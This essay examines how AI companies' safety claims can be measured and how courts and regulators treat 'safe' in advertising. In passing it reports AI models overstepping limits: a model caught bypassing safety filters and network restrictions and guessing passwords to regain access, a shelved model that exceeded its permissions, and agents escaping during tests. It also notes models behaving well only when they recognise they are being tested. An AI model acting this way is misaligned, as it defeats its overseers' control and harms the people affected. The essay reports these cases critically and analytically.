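The GPT-4 Technical Report gives both rates for a different test, which measured how often the models produced toxic, or abusive, language when continuing a piece of text. GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. That is a drop of 89%, but the 0.73% is the useful figure, because a firm that wanted GPT-4 to complete a million similar texts could expect about 7,300 toxic results and decide whether that was acceptable.

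OpenAI left its customers to do most of the work of using its models safely. Fortune (2023) quotes OpenAI's advice to take great care with the output of language models in high-stakes contexts, for instance by having a person review it or by "avoiding high-stakes uses altogether". This advice falls some way short of the clear indication Manheim had asked for of what people can safely use a model for. But it is at least a warning, and OpenAI also admitted that its models were "quite brittle" after training that made them "significantly safer".

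For GPT-5, OpenAI compared the severity of mistakes as well as their frequency. It reported that GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than its older model o3, and that when GPT-5 Thinking did give unsafe answers, they tended to do less harm. Risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, so this is an improvement on counting refusals. A model that gives ten slightly careless answers may well be safer than one that gives bomb-making instructions once.

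### A company with "safe" in its name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and helped start a company called Safe Superintelligence. In its founding statement, the company calls a safe superintelligence its "one goal and one product" and says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement doesn't mention any particular harm, threshold or test.

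The company's promise that safety will always remain ahead is empty, because an outsider cannot tell a month in which safety was ahead from one in which it had fallen behind. A company can state a goal without claiming to have reached it, and nobody can expect test results for a machine that doesn't exist, but this promise is about how the company works now.

The easiest promise to check is about business. GZERO Media reports that Sutskever told Bloomberg the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence, and that the company would do nothing else until then. If it launched a chatbot first, everyone would know its plans had changed. They could infer something about commercial pressure on the company, but very little about whether its technology was safe.

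Sutskever said more about harm in interviews. Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* quotes his minimum condition, that the system "will not harm humanity at a large scale". He told Bloomberg that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", internet companies' usual term for content moderation. By that standard, a superintelligence that caused a war would be unsafe, but one that only told offensive jokes would not. He had compared alignment with nuclear safety before, according to the transcript *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*.

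Sutskever's comparison to nuclear safety would be more informative with numbers, which nuclear engineers have. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes an upper limit that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended for nuclear power: a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, with a far stricter target for the design. If a superintelligence exposed all eight billion people to a risk at that upper limit, it would cause an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Sutskever presumably wouldn't want to adopt that limit, but he could still follow the nuclear practice of setting one before building.

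### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, often rates risks in words. In July 2026 it published a *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5's tests and risks, which rated alignment risk as "very low". Anthropic defined alignment risk as the risk of significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable. It added that this risk was higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable earlier systems.

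The card contains a lot of evidence, some of it unflattering. Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to bypass safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service without permission. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In one case, an intermediate version lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and found no sign that it was pursuing its own aims.

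"Very low" is harder to use than this evidence because Anthropic gives the rating without a probability or time period. It had given Claude Sonnet 5 the same rating in June, while saying that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models. It had also called the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work "very low but not negligible". Readers can tell that the risk rose while the label stayed the same, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

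In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", explaining that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5 therefore doesn't show that the newer model behaves worse, since Anthropic had changed its assessment before Opus 5.5 came out.

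This revision is the best evidence that the rating meant something, because Anthropic withdrew the more reassuring word after an incident. It would have been even better if Anthropic had said in advance what kind of incident would change the rating, since a company that decides afterwards can always decide that the latest incident doesn't count.

Much of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends on words like "unlikely". One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, and rates two of the possibilities they cover as only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but if all four pieces of evidence would miss the same hidden fault, together they provide little more support than one would.

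People can agree to use such words while meaning very different things by them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts all agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Readers of medical leaflets similarly take "rare" to mean a higher chance than the writers intend. European guidelines reserve the word for side effects that affect at most one patient in 1,000. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told some patients on cholesterol drugs that inflammation of the pancreas was a rare side effect, and gave others a figure. Both groups overestimated the chance, but patients who saw only the word put it at 18% on average, while those who saw the figure put it at about 2%.

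Defining the words in a separate table doesn't fix this. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading sentences from a UN climate report took its probability words to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. Putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence helped.

A reader who takes a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean 5% a year will think Anthropic has admitted to selling something unsafe by every mass-death threshold in the invented table. A reader who takes it to mean one in ten million will be completely reassured. Anthropic might find it hard to defend an exact figure, but a range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" would prevent both misunderstandings.

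### What a clean test is worth

Companies often support a safety claim with tests in which little or nothing went wrong. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials of a model without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of trials). If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that. To rule out more than one failure a day at the same confidence level, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

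*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Passing all of them would put a model's failure rate below about 1 in 670, but only if real use resembled the scenarios. Test designers usually choose difficult situations, so a model may well do better with ordinary users than in an audit, but it may also meet a situation that no designer thought of.

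More trials don't help if they all look in the wrong place. Say that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that the tests miss a dangerous model half the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. Then

P(dangerous | clean result) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11.

If 20 out of 100 models are dangerous and the tests catch ten of the dangerous ones, 90 models get clean results, and ten of those are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 11%, even if no one has published a standard. So the commenter who defended ARC's tests of GPT-4 was right to call them evidence.

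The strength of the evidence depends on the miss rate. If the tests miss one dangerous model in ten, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%. If they miss nine in ten, the chance only falls to about 18%, so the result is very weak evidence of safety. A second clean test that misses half of the dangerous models lowers an 11% chance to about 6% if it has different blind spots from the first, but leaves it at 11% if the blind spots are the same.

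Testers can estimate how often audits miss faults by training a model to have a hidden fault and seeing whether auditors find it. Anthropic's August report cites the company's experience with training processes it designed adversarially, which sounds like evidence of this kind. Auditors miss more faults when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave well only while people are watching. Anthropic noticed elevated levels of this recognition in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. It had used its own real code to make the tests more lifelike, and thought it unlikely that the problem had undermined its conclusions.

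Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic previously relied on a set of research tasks to show that its models couldn't greatly speed up AI research, since a model that failed the tasks clearly couldn't. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them. Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provides evidence that a model falls short of its risk threshold, and now relies mainly on its staff's experience that Opus 5 can't replace them. The reasoning is sound, because passing the tasks doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job. But readers now get the company's judgement instead of a result they could examine, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

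Biological weapons were a similar case. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests of biological skill. Anthropic still thought Opus 5 was less capable, partly because of a trial in which each model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, producing 17 designs in one and none in the other. A model that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four, so these runs are only weak evidence that Opus 5 is less capable. Anthropic notes that it hasn't run the trial at scale.

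### When a standard stops a release

When GPT-4o was one of its newest models, OpenAI wrote that it wouldn't release a model that scored above "Medium" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, until new safeguards lowered the score. This answers the question about withdrawal in advance. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's scoring, but an employee who saw the company release a model that still scored "High" would have known that it had broken its promise.

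In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. "Reliably" is vague, and nobody outside the company can say how many lapses it would have accepted. But OpenAI evidently had an internal limit and held the model back for exceeding it.

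The decision also makes OpenAI's future releases slightly more informative. If a company releases every model it builds, a release is no evidence of safety. If it holds back half of its dangerous models and none of its safe ones, the same calculation as for the tests shows that a 20% chance that a model is dangerous falls to about 11% once the company releases it. One shelved model isn't enough to estimate OpenAI's real figure, and the company could have had other reasons for the delay. Still, giving up a planned launch costs money, unlike printing "safer" on a web page.

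### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

OpenAI's page also says that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual responses, right after a sentence about making the model "safer and more aligned". A company that counts accuracy as safety can pass off ordinary improvements in its models as progress on safety.

Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) called this **safetywashing** and tried to measure how far safety benchmarks allowed it. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. Then they checked how closely the results of various safety benchmarks followed that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a safety benchmark ranked the models exactly as the capability score did, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two rankings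 were unrelated.

Scores on several well-known benchmarks had a correlation of around 0.8 with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores on tests of social bias followed capability much less closely. On a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to prefer safety benchmarks whose scores don't simply rise with general capability.

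If a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a developer who reports only that benchmark may have done no work on safety in particular. The correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark has nothing to do with safety. Expensive cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, and the brakes still matter. OpenAI was fairly open about this overlap in the GPT-4o period, writing that its models had become "significantly safer over time" partly because smarter models "typically make fewer factual errors", while also crediting specific work on safety. Janků and colleagues treat safetywashing as one reason outsiders find it hard to judge how much progress on safety is real.

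More recently, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many lacked a clear definition of the abstract quality they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 91 is better than one that scores 90 or whether the difference is due to which questions happened to be included.

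An overall score can also hide a decline. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had the best results so far on the company's behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits it was given. The system card reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when it worked as an agent without the finished product's extra safeguards. Both results can be correct. A customer worried about an agent deleting files would be right to call Opus 5.5 safer, but one worried about criminals getting help might not be.

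### Words borrowed from engineers

Khlaaf and Myers West worry about safety claims that mislead listeners, which is worse than telling them nothing. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. An army procurement official who hears that a model has a safety case, for example, may assume that it has passed the kind of scrutiny an aircraft gets.

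Khlaaf and Myers West give red teaming and safety cases as examples. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red teaming has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and patching the ones found. Engineers use a safety case to argue that a system meets an existing limit, whereas Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to claims that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined "catastrophe" or given a probability.

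The complaint about the missing probability is stronger than the one about the missing definition, since everyone recognises the worst catastrophes without a definition. Engineers do use probabilities, rating protective systems, such as emergency shutdown valves, by how often they fail when needed. A system at the lowest safety integrity level may fail up to one time in ten, and one at the highest no more than one time in 10,000. The 3,000 clean trials would take a system only to the boundary between the second and third levels, and reaching the top level would take about 30,000. But failure is much harder to define for a model that writes both poems and computer code than for a valve, which has one job.

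Khlaaf and Myers West think society should set these limits through democratic debate, and that technologists should only measure the risks. On that view, no AI company is entitled to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. The principle is reasonable, but legislatures have not yet set a probability. Until they do, a company has to use its own threshold, and it should at least publish it.

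### What developers can't say yet

Developers can fairly reply that early claims have to be provisional. Sutskever told Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that the most important work on the safety of superintelligence would come after the field had changed again. If he is right, any detailed standard he wrote today would probably apply to the wrong kind of system. But a provisional claim can still be meaningful. A forecaster who says at breakfast that there is a 10% chance of rain may raise it to 60% by noon, and people can still check at the end of the year whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when her breakfast forecast was 10%.

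Developers also have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how a model failed a test on viruses could help someone trying to grow one. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers during training. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on unpublished biological sequences so that it could be confident the model hadn't seen them.

Other reasons for giving little detail protect the company more than the public. Anthropic publishes only some of its figures on how much AI speeds up its own research, "for competitive reasons", though it relies on those figures to conclude that Opus 5 is below its threshold. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" next to Anthropic's much longer ones. Companies also have a legal incentive to be vague, since a precise claim is easier to prove false in court than general praise.

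Outside testers can help with secrets of both kinds if they see the details and publish their conclusion. METR and the firm Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had also tested Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model remains well below Anthropic's human researchers. Readers then have to trust METR, but METR doesn't earn money from sales of Claude.

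Most of what a reader needs to judge a safety claim isn't secret. For example, a company could write that its model is safe for summarising patients' notes in hospitals where a nurse checks every summary, because it left out a drug allergy in fewer than one in 10,000 test cases. It could add that it will suspend the service if monitoring finds a rate above one in 5,000. Publishing this wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and a hospital could check the claim by counting the allergies missing from its summaries.

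## How do courts and regulators treat "safe" in advertising?

A company that says its product fails once in 10,000 uses can lose a lawsuit over that figure. If it says only that it puts safety first, an American court will probably dismiss the case before anyone examines the product. Lawyers call such a claim **puffery**, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer or investor to rely on.

### From praise to fact

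Suppose a competitor sues a helmet maker over two advertisements, "Ride with peace of mind" and "Halves the risk of concussion". The judge must first decide whether a reasonable buyer would rely on either. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2015), Jon Tigar, a federal judge in San Francisco, quoted the test that courts in his region use. A claim may be a statement of fact if it is quantifiable or describes specific or absolute characteristics of a product, while a general, subjective claim is puffery. The helmet suit would therefore continue only over the concussion claim, which is quantifiable.

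A factual claim has to be true, and even a true one is unlawful if it misleads buyers. If a helmet maker advertises that its helmet halves the risk of concussion, a competitor who sues has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has less to prove. Since a 1972 decision about a sunburn remedy, it has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. A helmet maker that never ran any tests has broken this rule even if the helmet does halve the risk.

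These rules protect vague claims. If the helmet maker has no tests, it can drop the figure and keep the phrase "peace of mind", which requires no evidence. Buyers may still think that the helmet prevents concussions. A rival that paid for tests and prints the results takes on a legal risk that the first company avoids.

The legal protection for puffery depends on the assumption that buyers ignore vague praise. Judges usually decide whether buyers would ignore a claim by reading the advertisement, without asking any buyers. When the advertising researchers Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll asked people in 1980, many believed the puffery they had read.

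### The safe tyre

Regulators have sometimes treated an unqualified "safe" as a promise. In the early 1970s the FTC objected to an advertisement for "The Safe Tire", in which Firestone told buyers they would get a safe tyre whatever they paid. The FTC concluded that the advertisement promised that every tyre was free of defects, which Firestone had no way of knowing. About 15% of people surveyed had understood the advertisement this way. An appeals court agreed with the FTC in 1973.

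The FTC didn't need most people to read "safe" as a guarantee, because if one buyer in seven takes a slogan that way, many drivers will trust their tyres too much. Most people use the word less strictly, and a few years later Justice Stevens wrote in the benzene case that it doesn't mean "risk-free".

"Safer" and "safest" are easier to treat as factual claims, because a comparison doesn't need a threshold. Tigar cites a Colorado judge who thought a jury could take "safest" to mean more likely than any competing product to keep people from harm. A judge in New Mexico held that buyers who read "safer" might reasonably believe the seller had done some testing.

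### The safest rides on the road

Nineteen California taxi companies sued Uber in March 2015 over its claims about safety. They said that their own drivers gave fingerprints for background checks that had no time limit, took safety training and passed a written exam. Uber's checks involved no fingerprints and went back only a limited number of years. Uber asked Tigar to dismiss the case, arguing that everything it had said was puffery. He disagreed about most of it:

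| What Uber said | Tigar's decision | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Going the distance to put people first" | Puffery | Nobody could measure it |
| "Background checks you can trust" | Puffery | General and subjective |
| "Setting the strictest safety standards possible" | Taxi companies can sue | A specific claim that someone could test |
| Safety that is "already best in class" | Taxi companies can sue | A consumer could take it as objective fact |
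| Checks "often more rigorous" than those for taxi drivers | Taxi companies can sue | An explicit comparison |
| A $1 fee that supports "the safest possible platform" | Taxi companies can sue | It appears on receipts and may persuade riders to come back |
| "Every ride on the Uber platform is safer than a taxi" | Dismissed | Uber said it to a journalist, so it wasn't advertising |

Tigar said that some of the remaining statements might still turn out to be puffery, but that a reader of the whole campaign could conclude that an Uber ride was measurably safer, meaning statistically more likely to keep riders from harm.

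Uber also argued that phrases such as "we are committed to" made its claims merely aspirational. Tigar accepted that nobody can measure a commitment. But Uber had written that it was committed to improving its "already best in class safety", and the quoted phrase is a factual claim about its current safety, even though it is part of a promise.

Uber's claim that every ride was safer than a taxi, in the last row of the table, was probably its most definite statement about safety, but the taxi companies couldn't sue over it. Tigar held that an independent article on whether Uber was safe dealt with a matter of public concern, so the Constitution protected Uber's quoted replies. On this reasoning, an AI company's chief executive can say things about safety in an interview that would be legally risky on the product page.

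Other judges read the same words differently. In *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies* (2016), a court held that "the safest ride on the road" was puffery because a claim covering the whole world was too broad to verify. In *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2016), a New York court found that similar statements were generally puffery. Tigar's reading seems closer to how a customer would understand the slogan. A woman choosing between an Uber and a taxi in Los Angeles needs only a comparison for that city, which somebody could make using injuries per million miles.

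Nobody made that comparison in court. The taxi companies later dropped the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. Courthouse News notes that this typically signals a private settlement. In a separate case, Uber agreed in 2016 to pay riders $28.5 million and to stop calling its charge a "Safe Rides Fee", which became a "booking fee".

### Tesla's investors and Tesla's Autopilot

Investors face a similar rule. In the leading decision that Uber relied on, from a case against the bank UBS, the court held that general statements about reputation, integrity and ethics are puffery. Investors who claim fraud also have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so even fairly specific claims are hard to challenge.

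Tesla shareholders accused the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of exaggerating how safe and capable its driver-assistance systems were. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their complaint in September 2024 because some of the statements were about Tesla's plans, and the shareholders hadn't shown that others were false or that Musk had known they were.

Investors who sue over safety claims do better in court when the company has published a figure. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misreported its injury rates. A judge let the case go ahead, and the shareholders later settled for $265 million.

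In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both features required drivers to watch the road at all times. Each name suggests a use for which the car is safe, though neither includes the word "safe". A driver who believes that his car drives itself may start reading his messages. Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay alert on its website and in its manuals.

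In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge found that the term "Autopilot" was ambiguous in a way that let Tesla mislead people while keeping some room to deny it. Under the puffery rule, by contrast, ambiguity usually helps the advertiser.

The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in the state and would keep its licences. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

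### A label that can't say "safe"

American pesticide law bars the word "safe" from labels, so regulators don't have to decide how buyers will understand it. Section 156.10 of the federal pesticide regulations lists false or misleading label statements, including claims that a product is "safe", "harmless" or "nontoxic to humans and pets", even if the manufacturer adds "when used as directed". It also lists vague comparisons, such as "among the least toxic chemicals known".

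A manufacturer therefore can't make the claim acceptable by specifying a use, although doing so would normally make it more informative. Pesticides are a special case because they are made to kill something. A parent who reads that an ant powder is "safe when used as directed" may remember only "safe" and leave the powder within a toddler's reach.

The regulations replace "safe" with words that have written criteria. If half of the test animals die from swallowing 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, the label must say "Danger". Between 50 and 500 milligrams it must say "Warning", and between 500 and 5,000 it must say "Caution". Other tests, such as those for skin and eyes, can lead to a stronger word. Shoppers can use these words to compare products, though they don't learn exactly how risky a product is in their kitchen.

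Manufacturers have tried other ways to suggest that their products are safe. Monsanto advertised its weedkiller Roundup as less toxic than table salt. New York's attorney general objected, and in 1996 the company agreed to stop making such claims in the state.

A ban on calling AI products "safe" would remove many slogans. It would also prohibit careful claims, such as that a model is safe for summarising patients' notes when a nurse checks them, though the company could still publthe error rate. Deciding what the label should say instead is harder. Toxicity can be measured simply, by the dose that kills half the rats tested, but regulators have no comparable test that works for every use of a chatbot.

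### California's law on statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Since January 2026, it has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they must not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

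The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

The law wouldn't apply to a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, because one teenager's death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. It could apply to a claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. It could also apply to a rating of catastrophic risk such as "very low", but a prosecutor would struggle to prove the rating false without knowing what probability it stood for.

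The rule about frameworks partly avoids this difficulty, because a prosecutor doesn't have to show what "safe" means if the company has already written down what it will do before releasing a model. The first prominent allegation that a company had broken such a commitment came within weeks of the law taking effect.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

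OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI's staff may have intended its reading from the start. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and after the release an outsider had to work out what it required. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, American courts generally read it against the insurer that drafted it, which gives insurers a reason to write clearly. SB 53 does not require unclear frameworks to be read against the companies that wrote them. If anything, an unclear framework makes it easier for a company to argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

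### The states go to court

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built strong protections for younger users (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

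The outcome will depend largely on how the judges understand "safe". If they read it as the FTC read "The Safe Tire", a few proven cases of ChatGPT coaching someone towards suicide could be enough to establish the states' case. If they take it to mean that serious harm is rare, the states will need to show how often such harm happens. OpenAI could also argue that its general statements were puffery, though a parent choosing a chatbot for a 13-year-old has better reason to rely on "safe" than a rider has to rely on "people first".

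California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents during OpenAI's tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. These assurances are more specific than a slogan, and logs and staff records should show whether anyone was monitoring the experiments.

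Bonta is using the state's Unfair Competition Law. Tigar had dismissed the taxi companies' claim under the same law because they hadn't relied on Uber's advertisements themselves, but public prosecutors don't have to show reliance. Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public. That claim doesn't depend on what the company said about safety, so vague wording would not be a defence.

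OpenAI disputes the case. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. No court has yet tested the allegations.

### What the FTC is looking for

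The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and harm to consumers. A company can treat people unfairly without deceiving them, for instance by exposing them to a serious danger that they can't avoid. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarises the FTC's standard for deception as requiring a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

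Safety claims appear to be part of the inquiry, though perhaps not the main part. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies document demands of more than 50 pages each. A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials. It would have little use for those materials if it were interested only in the incidents. But the FTC hasn't identified any claim that it considers deceptive.

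On 26 October it demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) noted early in November that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company. Anthropic had applied to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. A public company also has to consider how shareholders will read its statements on safety, as Tesla and Massey did.

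### Europe puts the burden on the advertiser

The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices also tolerates puffery, meaning exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally, but it forbids advertisers to deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics, which expressly include its risks. European courts and authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. In an American court, a competitor who sues normally has to prove that the claim is false.

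The EU has gone further on environmental claims. Since 27 September 2026, it has banned companies from using general terms such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. A vague claim now requires more evidence than a precise one, so companies can no longer use vagueness to avoid proving what they say. A company that can't justify "eco-friendly" can still say that its bottle contains 80% recycled plastic, if that is true. The rule doesn't cover "safe", but the same method could work for it if someone first defined excellent safety performance.

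### Do penalties make companies say less?

Until at least late October 2014, Uber claimed on its website to screen drivers using "industry-leading standards". It then changed the phrase to "constantly improving standards", as Tigar records. In December the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued over the old wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge in California Says Uber Must Face Taxi Suit over Safety Claims* (2015). A rival with better checks could have disproved the old phrase. The new one is harder to disprove because even a poor screening process can be constantly improving, though Uber may have had other reasons for the change.

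Investor lawsuits provide better evidence. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies whose shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. They found no sign that the companies improved their disclosures afterwards, and the companies tended to provide less information.

The threat of a lawsuit can also lead companies to disclose bad news. The accounting researcher Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that companies announce bad earnings early partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over news that the company didn't hide. An AI developer might likewise disclose a failed test promptly for fear that a court would hold a delay against it.

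Climate claims offer a closer parallel to safety advertising. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies with climate targets, and nearly a quarter didn't plan to publicise their progress beyond the minimum, a practice now called "greenhushing". South Pole sells climate services, and it couldn't show how much of the silence was due to fear of being caught out. No comparable study has established whether AI developers have become quieter about safety.

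Penalties are meant to stop companies from making false claims, but they can also lead a company to withhold a true and useful figure, such as how often its chatbot misses a drug allergy, because its lawyers prefer a statement nobody can disprove. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and report on new models. It can't force them to write clearly, and the dispute over "in conjunction with" suggests that they won't always do so.
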